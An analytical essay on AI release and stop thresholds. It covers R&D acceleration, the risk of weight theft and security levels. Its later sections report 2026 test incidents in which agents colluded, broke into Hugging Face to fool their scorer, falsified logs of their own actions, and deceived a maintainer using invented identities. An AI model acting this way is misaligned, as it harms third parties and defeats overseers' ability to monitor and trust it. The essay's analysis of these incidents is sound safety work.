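Agreement between companies would make stopping easier. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within one company, where managers put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs coordination that outsiders can verify. It says the world would benefit from a mechanism for such coordination as soon as possible. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed,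 according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Supporting a joint slowdown does not yet commit these companies to stop at any particular level of risk.

Commercial pressure is also growing. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that in November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest such offering ever. New shareholders may make a long pause harder for a company to defend, although an accident would cost them money too.

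### Whether faster research could remove the choice

Development could also reach a point of no return. If AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, each new model may speed up work on the next. People might then have too little time to notice a danger and act, or might lose the ability to stop the systems.

Whether this happens depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each new generation of models doubles the speed of research, and the first generation takes 12 months. If each further generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If each needs three times as much, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI is speeding up research more than ever. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed for METR a paper with a more serious model of whether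 this feedback could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining.

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and they guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

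The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is probably not real, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are.

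Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also thought causes other than AI had played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025.

The best evidence against self-sustaining acceleration comes from Anthropic's staff, who told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and does not yet make fully autonomous contributions on a large scale. In informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If the polls were even roughly right, a twelvefold gain for individuals had produced only a twofold gain for the company. That would suggest that something other than individual productivity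 was limiting the company, perhaps computing power for experiments or the judgement needed to choose them.

METR looked for bottlenecks of this kind and found none that would clearly prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, since its view had changed several times as it received more information. The index could also understate the acceleration if AI takes over more research tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the feedback stays strong. METR's data show that progress sped up, but one faster year is not enough to tell whether generation times will keep shrinking or soon start to grow.

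Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup could show others how to go faster. Both points are fair. If he is right about the second, the spread of discoveries that speed up research is also irreversible, and a pause at Anthropic wouldn't undo it.

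Even a one-off doubling of the speed of progress makes a stop threshold harder to use, because a two-month test now misses as much progress as a four-month test used to. Between August and October, while METR was at work, Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that measurement is also getting harder.

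In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. GovAI's description of Anthropic's policy suggests that crossing a threshold would not necessarily stop anything, because at the automated research threshold the company commits only to pursuing the relevant safety goals.

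For this danger, irreversibility is an argument for stopping earlier. A developer that needs eight weeks to recognise a problem and halt should set its threshold at least eight weeks of progress before the point where stopping would no longer work. If research then doubles in speed, eight weeks cover what used to be sixteen weeks of progress, so the developer has to lower the threshold.

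## Theft and insider misuse of weights that are held back

Someone can still steal a model's weights when the developer withholds them. The theft is as irreversible as publication, because the developer can lock the thief out afterwards but can't recall the copy.

Theft differs from release in who gets the model. Most people who download a published model want to write software, do research or save money. There may be only one thief, but a thief wants the model enough to commit a serious crime for it, and is therefore much more likely to do harm than the average downloader.

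### What thieves and insiders do with a model

A thief who posts the weights online does roughly as much harm as the developer would have done by publishing them, and perhaps more, because a developer that plans a release can first add safety training and give software makers time to fix flaws. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

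A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, because publishing it would arm the government's rivals and alert the developer. Novices with dangerous ambitions would then be no better off. But the government could retrain the model for its own cyberattacks, and the developer might never find out. A public release would warn defenders and give them a copy of the model to test their systems with, but a secret theft would do neither. For some targets, a secret theft could therefore be worse than publication.

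An insider can also misuse a model without copying anything. Fortune (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group got into Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had reserved for trusted defenders, on the day it was announced in April 2026. They got in partly because one of them worked for a contractor. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own core systems were affected.

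The group reportedly gained access to Mythos but not to its weights. Anthropic can cut off such access once it discovers it, so this kind of misuse is more like abuse of a hosted model than a release of weights. It can still be serious, because insiders may have access to more dangerous versions than customers do. Meta, for example, typically assesses a model's risk on a version without safeguards, so some of its staff have to work with one.

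### A simple model of theft

Suppose thieves steal a held model at a constant rate of r per year, and the developer holds it for T years. The chance that nobody steals it in that time is exp(−rT), where exp is the exponential function. Let k be the harm a theft does as a share of the harm a full release would do. The share of release harm to expect from holding the model is then:

f = k(1 − exp(−rT))

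The figures in the table are illustrative and assume that a theft does half as much harm as a release, so k = 0.5.

| Theft rate per year | f after 3 months | f after 1 year | f after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 5% | 13% |
| 30% | 3.6% | 13% | 30% |

With good security, a developer that withholds a model's weights for a year should expect about 1% of the harm that publishing them would have done. With poor security, it should expect about 13%.

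The risk of theft only slightly weakens the case for withholding weights. With the invented numbers used earlier for the release decision, a developer should publish at once only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 0.10%. If waiting also exposes the public to 13% of the release harm, that threshold rises to 0.12%. Even if the share were 50%, the threshold would be only 0.2%. "Somebody will steal it anyway" is therefore a poor argument for publishing a model, unless theft is nearly certain and nearly as harmful as release. Theft matters more when deciding whether to keep building dangerous models, and a larger share of harm from theft is a reason to put the stop threshold closer to the release threshold.

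Holding time (T) matters because the risk lasts as long as the weights exist and are still worth stealing. A developer that decides against a release but keeps the file for three years runs the risk for all three. If someone else publishes an equally capable model after six months, a later theft adds little, so T is in effect six months.

The rate r rises with the number of people who have access to the weights. Suppose outsiders steal the weights at a rate of 1% a year, and each person who can copy them adds 0.01 percentage points. With 20 such people, r is 1.2% and f after a year is 0.6%. With 1,000, r is 11% and f is about 5%. If those 1,000 people work through software that makes copying harder and cuts each person's contribution by 90%, r falls to 2% and f to about 1%.

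The expected harm from theft depends on who is likely to steal the weights as well as how likely theft is. If a thief who publishes the weights does as much harm as a release (k = 1), and a state that keeps them secret does a fifth as much (k = 0.2), a 1% annual rate of theft by the first contributes about as much to f as a 5% annual rate by the second.

Rivals who have already copied some of a model's ability gain less from stealing its weights, which also makes k smaller. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA said that six China-based AI firms had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

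The formula's least realistic assumption is that r is constant. Thieves want the best models most, so r probably rises with capability. The models in the gap are too dangerous to publish, and some will be among the most attractive to steal. Anthropic moved staff to security in the spring of 2026 partly for this reason. A developer that estimated r from its experience with weaker models would probably underestimate it.

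### RAND's five security levels

Nobody can measure r directly, but a widely used scale exists for the defences that should reduce it. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in the 2024 RAND report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. They defined each level by the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures RAND lists |
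|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Storing weights only on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Letting staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the system |
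| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keeping weights on a completely isolated network, except those in use for customers |

RAND's scale covers insider threats only from SL3 up, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A company could therefore meet SL2 and still be vulnerable to a disgruntled engineer.

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The experts disagreed about what the top levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Even if a developer announced that it had reached SL4, outsiders could not reliably estimate r from that.

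Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security roughly in line with SL2 on RAND's scale for models that reach its threshold for helping with biological and similar weapons, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes a first set of requirements for RAND's top level and cites American government standards for protecting secret information. According to its abstract, developers need standards that are designed for AI data centres and preserve productivity.

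More recent work suggests that much remains to be done to secure weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. Respondents ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first for importance, and confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights while a model is running, fourth. RAND's experts had agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step and that companies could take it soon.

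Gekker and colleagues also conclude that state threats exceed what any company can deal with alone. Several of them work for Irregular, a security firm that could profit if developers followed their advice, and they disclose this. The conclusion is still plausible, since RAND, a non-profit, reached a similar one two years earlier.

### What is known about actual thefts

The public record contains few confirmed thefts of leading models' weights, but this is only weak evidence that r is low. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Sophisticated intruders often stay in a system for years before anyone notices. Counting only the known cases would therefore underestimate the most capable attackers most.

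Developers' own statements don't show how often their security would stop an attack. For example, Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* reports OpenAI's statement that it designed its security programme to protect against insiders, cybercriminals and nation states. Those are the right attackers to cover, but the statement doesn't include a success rate.

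OpenAI found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, and prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). Investigators allege that they found a second device in his bag. A court later ordered his detention after prosecutors described contacts with a Saudi royal (The Hacker News, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge*). These are allegations, and the criminal complaint does not explain what he meant to do with any recordings.

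If the allegations are true, the case shows how an employee could become a threat without accessing the weights, since what executives say in a meeting might help a rival build a similar model. RAND extended its work to this problem in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which notes that a person can pass on some valuable research methods in a brief conversation, whereas model weights are large files. A developer could therefore protect its weights perfectly and still lose some of the knowledge behind them.

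An employee allegedly entered a room at OpenAI that he had no clearance for and left a recorder there. OpenAI's security staff found it two days later. Together with the reported access to Mythos, the case suggests that people with some legitimate access deserve at least as much attention as outside hackers. RAND's experts broadly agreed, although they were more divided about many of the advanced attacks that only states can carry out.

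### The security terms in Meta's framework

Meta attaches security measures to each of its risk tiers. In 2025 it promised to limit access to High models to the core research team, and access to Critical models to a small number of experts. It also promised to protect both against hacking and exfiltration, which means a person or the model itself copying the weights out of the company. It made this promise without qualification for High models, but for Critical models only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta kept this difference in 2026.

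On a literal reading, Meta makes a weaker promise about the more dangerous model. It probably didn't intend this. A likelier explanation is that a Critical model needs protection from the most capable states, and Meta didn't want to guarantee protection that no company can deliver.

That explains "technically feasible" but not "commercially practicable", which adds a limit based on cost or inconvenience. Suppose a security measure costs $200 million, saves Meta $50 million in expected losses from theft, and prevents $1 billion of expected harm to other people. The measure is well worth having, but Meta could reasonably call it commercially impracticable. Gekker and colleagues want governments to invest in security measures that companies can't justify commercially.

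In 2026 Meta partly closed this loophole by promising, outside the table, to validate safeguards before it continues developing a Critical model. If the danger of theft made the model Critical, those safeguards have to include security. Meta could still decide that adequate security was too expensive, but then it would have to stop developing the model.

The 2026 version also drops the language limiting access to a core research team or a small number of experts. Meta instead promises "heightened access controls", which could mean access for 20 people or for 500. The change makes sense at High, because Meta can now deploy High models with safeguards, and a core research team could hardly run a product for millions of users. But the number of people who can copy the weights affects r, and it is one of the few such factors that a company could easily report.

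RAND's experts disagreed strongly about that number. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts it to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Meta promises to publish an overview of its approach to weight security with each model's preparedness report, and that overview could include the number.

### Whether good security would end development

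Meta says the tight access limits that a Critical model needs are "functionally incompatible" with active development. If that is right, the need to secure such a model is a reason to stop developing it.

The weakness in this argument is that people can work with a model without being able to copy it. RAND points out that most uses of weights do not require unrestricted read access. At SL3, staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder. An engineer can start a training run, test the result and read the scores without being able to copy the weights. A large team could therefore keep working on a model that only a few people could copy.

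Meta's claim is more convincing at SL5. RAND's measures at that level include supervised access for everyone and a ban on connecting outside devices to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault. RAND expected that developers would need new hardware before they could run models for customers under these conditions. Research would be slow and frustrating, though probably not impossible.

A case from July 2026 also points to delay rather than a halt. Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat* that OpenAI imposed strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" after its models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Those controls were a response to escaped models rather than theft, and they were much less demanding than SL5. Still, a developer can often improve security by accepting slower research before it has to stop altogether.

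Meta's claim that the security measures a Critical model needs are incompatible with development is hard to reconcile with its own rule, which allows development to continue under adequate safeguards. That permission is useless if the safeguards include measures that make development impossible, and if Meta can apply the measures and continue, they aren't incompatible with development. Meta may simply mean that its present tools can't protect a Critical model while a large team works on it, and that development could resume once it has better ones. That position would be reasonable, and it would be a reason to build better tools before they are needed.

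The argument is stronger for insider misuse than for theft. An engineer who is prevented from copying the weights can still ask an unfiltered model for help with a weapon. The developer can log requests, require a second person's approval for dangerous work and give most staff a filtered version. But somebody has to test the unfiltered model, and each additional tester is another person who could misuse it. For a model that could guide one person through a catastrophic attack, a company might reasonably cut the team until normal development was no longer possible.

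Stopping development makes weights safer only if the developer also restricts access to them. In the earlier example, 1,000 people at the company can copy the weights and r is 11%. If the company halts training but leaves access unchanged, r stays at 11%, and f grows from about 5% after one year to 10% after two. If it also cuts access to 20 people, r falls to 1.2%, and f is about 1% after two years. A developer that never expects to use the model again can delete every copy it has, which ends the risk of further theft but does nothing about copies somebody has already taken.

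## Harm done by models before any release

An unpublished model can do harm even if nobody steals it. Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. An agent can act against its developer's intentions during training, in a test, or while staff use it for their own work. Researchers call a model misaligned if it tends to pursue something other than what its developer wants.

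In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AISI each disclosed that agents had targeted real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had published or stolen these models' weights.

### How a model can do harm inside a company

Companies often use their newest models internally before customers get them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines this practice and notes that the AI research community understands these systems least, because companies may use them only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal models differ from public ones in their configuration, access and the importance of their work. For example, a company might run an internal model without the usual safeguards, let it edit the company's own code, and have it help build the next model.

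A misaligned model that does AI research could sabotage it. Suppose a company asks such a model to write part of its safety tests, and the model secretly makes one of them too easy to pass. In the earlier example, further development justified up to 100 units of harm because it raised the share of dangerous models that the developer's tests caught, from 50% to 60%. If sabotage keeps the real figure at 50%, further development has no safety benefit and justifies no harm. The company would continue anyway, because its tests would appear to have improved.

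Research could also speed up without anyone noticing how far it had advanced. Even an obedient model could help researchers so much that new abilities appear before the company has tests for them. Outsiders would have even less warning, since they can't examine an unreleased model. METR needed 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models.

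*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that current rules require little disclosure about internal development and use, and that most obligations begin when a company releases a system externally.

An agent can also simply attack something, which is what happened in 2026.

### Why uplift does not measure this danger

Uplift studies measure how much a model helps human attackers, and a model that acts on its own has none to help. A rough formula for the expected harm from a held model would instead be:

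expected harm = number of runs × chance that a run goes out of bounds × average harm when it does

A run is one attempt at a task by one agent. Uplift tests still provide some evidence about the last term, because a model that can't help a hacker probably can't do much hacking itself. But they provide little evidence about the chance that a run goes out of bounds, which depends on the model's tendencies and how the company has set it up.

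After its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI measured how much a model's set-up affects its behaviour. It found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. Someone who stole the weights would get the same uplift whichever set-up OpenAI had used.

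Marginal risk is also a poor measure of the harm a model can do before release. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, criminals gain little from a second one. But a misaligned model with access to its developer's systems is as dangerous to those systems as it was before the rival's release.

Companies test models on such a large scale that even a low rate of harm can produce several incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers a review of 141,006 test runs in which the company's Claude models could have reached the internet. Six runs, or about one in 23,500, led to unauthorised access to real organisations. The rate may have been much higher among runs that actually had an open connection. If a developer halves the rate but does five times as many runs, it should expect two and a half times as many incidents.

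### What the agents reached

The table combines the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic with METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*.

| Who ran the test | Models | Available to customers at the time? | What the agents reached | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A research model (about 95% of the agents in the attack) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | Research model no, GPT-5.6 Sol yes | Hugging Face's production systems, and accounts or software belonging to customers of two other services | Agents downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data |
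| Anthropic and its partner Irregular | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic does not say | One company's production systems | Agents extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic does not say | 15 systems that ran a malicious software package it had published | The model took a security company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems |
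| Anthropic and Irregular | An internal research model | No | One company's web application | The model stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without the developers' cyber filters | Both had already had customers, but not in this configuration | People and projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code | AISI found no resulting real-world harm |

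These incidents involved both unreleased models and models that customers could already use, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure what the models could do, the testers had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. A developer has to run a model without these safeguards before it can decide whether to release it, so the testing that a cautious release policy requires carries this danger.

OpenAI's case was by far the largest. The company started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of the programs that process datasets in Hugging Face's production systems and gained administrator-level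 access to part of its infrastructure.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their exercises. METR, however, found that the agents already had answers the automated scorer would have accepted, but believed it would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

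According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, described an agent that "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, and behaved somewhat cautiously. This fits METR's finding about motive, but it doesn't make the attack innocent. METR also found that agents recognised the activity was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

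AISI's most serious case was much smaller but involved more deception. An agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

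### Misconfiguration or the model's own conduct

Anthropic has the best case for blaming the set-up. It told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the connection was open. Claude did not deliberately try to escape. Its task was to break into another machine, and it treated the real machines it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent.)

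An open connection can explain how all three models reached real systems, but not why they behaved so differently after making the same mistake. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and never reconsidered. Only the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, and by then it had already broken in.

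Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that it would need more testing to be confident. The models were working on different exercises, and there were only six runs in all. AISI's results for Mythos 5 were poor, even though it was newer than Opus 4.7.

AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 out-of-bounds actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If each run used one model, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The true difference could be smaller, because the runs were not independent: some agents reused accounts and materials that earlier ones had left behind. Even so, the comparison illustrates how little evaluators could learn about this danger from an uplift score, since both models attempted the same exercise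 under similarly permissive conditions.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had to escape. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the intended task. AISI considers this only part of the explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. It isn't sure when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

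OpenAI's case is the hardest to blame on a misunderstanding, because METR found that the instructions clearly limited the agents to one specified weakness in each target. Impossible exercises did contribute, since an agent that has learned not to give up has a strong reason to look for another way when it cannot succeed honestly. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22%), and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

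OpenAI's training had also encouraged this habit. When a training task was faulty, the research model sometimes got a reward for probing the surrounding infrastructure, and it did this more often as one of its training runs went on. OpenAI had also trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, both of which are useful in ordinary work.

OpenAI calls the result misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario", which arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. That combination may well be rare, but people often give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, and companies want agents that persist and cooperate. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from tests or fabricated results. These incidents vary widely in seriousness, and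 most did not involve an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but they make it harder to treat misbehaviour of this general kind as a freak event.

### What control over the models achieved

One reading of these incidents is that holding a model is itself dangerous, because a company can lose track of what its agents are doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal software service, and it took the service offline. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again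 the next day.

Anthropic took longer to notice. Its earliest incidents happened in April, and it found them in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its own tests. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

These events can also be read the opposite way, as showing the advantage of keeping the weights, because once the companies understood what had happened, they could respond in ways that a public release would have ruled out. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alarm. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights, although it found and shut down one more version six days later. If OpenAI had published those weights, other people could have kept running the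 same persistent agents, with or without the instructions that make them safer.

The developers' control over the weights helped mainly by preventing further attacks, and did much less to limit those already under way. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. The public registry where Mythos 5 had published its malicious package automatically removed it after about an hour. In the AISI case, a human maintainer kept the agent's code out of the project by refusing to approve it. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

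Harmful incidents before release do not support publishing the weights sooner. A developer that publishes a model normally keeps using and improving it, so the danger inside the company remains, and outsiders' copies add to it. The incidents are evidence against continuing to develop and test a model without better containment. They therefore bear on where to set the threshold for stopping development, and on whether a developer can safely assume that an unreleased model will do little harm.

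Openness could help by exposing models to public scrutiny. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that such scrutiny often pushes companies to fix problems once they become visible, and that internal models escape it. A developer can provide some of it by inviting outside investigators. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and how they had reasoned. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data.

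METR's access had serious limits. OpenAI defined the period under review, and the investigation covered only seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without a notice to readers. METR could not run the research model, because OpenAI had shut it down. METR had too many records to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR noticed no deliberate deception, but was not confident it would have detected any.

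In around 7% of the records, an agent had falsified the account of its own actions. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests of a technique for use against the automated scorer, and there was little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. Still, a developer that relies on such records to decide whether a model is safe needs to know that the model hasn't altered them.

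None of these incidents came close to the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent. They are good evidence that unreleased models can do real damage, but much weaker evidence of how likely such a model is to cause a disaster. The companies have since changed their practices, including through the pauses described earlier, so the same mistakes may be less likely. But the next models will be more capable, and companies will probably run them more often and with more access.

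### Loss of control in Meta's framework

In its April 2026 framework, Meta accepts that the danger of losing control of AI does not depend on release, and that internal use may be about as likely to cause it as any other deployment. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have large effects on the real world, and have no feasible way to regain that ability.

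Meta's definition would exclude all the incidents of 2026, because people regained control. Meta tries to catch the problem earlier by watching for the failure of two safeguards, evaluating a model before deployment and monitoring it in operation. Evaluation could fail if research outpaces testing or a model behaves differently in tests. Monitoring could fail if a model disables its monitors or learns to evade them. The falsified records at OpenAI are a modest real example of an attempt to corrupt oversight, though the agents were trying to get a better score.

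The framework defines its weapons thresholds by uplift, but loss of control requires different evidence. So Meta says it will test models' propensities (what they tend to do when they have the chance) as well as their capabilities.

If internal use is about as dangerous as release, the release and stop thresholds for this risk should be close together. Alder, the invented company that tolerates 24 units of harm, had a release threshold of 4 and a stop threshold of 8 because it thought a held model was half as exposed as a released one. Suppose it now scores models on their tendency and ability to escape control, and raises the exposure factor for a held model from 3 to 5. Its stop threshold falls to 24 ÷ 5 = 4.8, while its release threshold stays at 4.

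Meta's tiers can produce a similar result, depending on what "deployment" means. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta lists internal deployment as one type. If the table uses the word the same way, a model rated High for loss of control would need validated safeguards before Meta's own staff could use it, and a model that was dangerous even during training would be Critical. If "deployment" in the table means only giving outsiders access, nothing in the High tier would restrict internal use. Meta should say which it means, because this determines whether the rule would cover a model like OpenAI's research model.

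Meta also promises to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use regularly. It will summarize its assessments for "relevant authorities" in an internal-use risk report "as appropriate", with faster updates if dangerous capabilities increase at an unprecedented rate. The report will draw particularly on monitoring and on tests designed for internal threats. This is useful because officials could learn about a dangerous model before its release. But Meta decides when a summary is appropriate and does not promise to publish it. Its public preparedness reports will include evidence from internal use, but Meta commits to publishing them only in connection with a deployment or release. The public might therefore never hear about a research model that Meta used internally and never intended to release.

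## Whether a wide gap is principled or convenient

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, a thief can steal them, an employee can misuse the model, and its agents can attack strangers. Publishing the weights is usually more dangerous still, because most of these risks remain and release adds new ones. This supports a lower bar for release than for continued development even without irreversibility, and a little more algebra shows how wide the gap can reasonably be.

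### One limit on harm, two thresholds

Publishing the weights of a single finished model does not remove the dangers the model poses inside the company. Theft stops mattering only because everyone can now have what a thief would have taken, and the developer can no longer control what anyone does with it.

A developer with a single limit on expected harm therefore reaches that limit at a lower capability level if it publishes the weights. This is why Alder, the invented company, had two thresholds despite having only one limit. The argument doesn't depend on permanence. If published weights deleted themselves after a year, criminals could still use unfiltered copies during that year, and Alder would still withhold a model at a lower score than the one at which it stopped development.

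In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), the chief technology officer of Mozilla, doubts that companies prevent much harm by keeping their weights private. Krikorian argues that the power to revoke access comes from a contract with customers, and that the people Anthropic's chief executive worries about were never customers. Some evidently were, since CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and banned and reported the accounts. Krikorian's argument is stronger for models that are no more capable than what is already public, because a banned user can instead download one of the two million open models on Hugging Face.

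Other defenders of open models reject the comparison itself. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* disputes that open-weight models pose a greater risk than equally powerful closed ones, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that they are not inherently less secure. This is true of some kinds of security. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites government tests in which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. In a hijacking, an outsider slips instructions to somebody else's agent, so the agent's owner has no reason to remove the protection. Refusals are different because they protect other people from the owner, who can train the model to stop refusing.

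The exposure argument has one important exception. It compares the same model in two states, whereas a decision to continue training concerns the model that training will produce. Some harms arise only from abilities that further training adds, such as evading monitoring or speeding up AI research beyond what people can follow.

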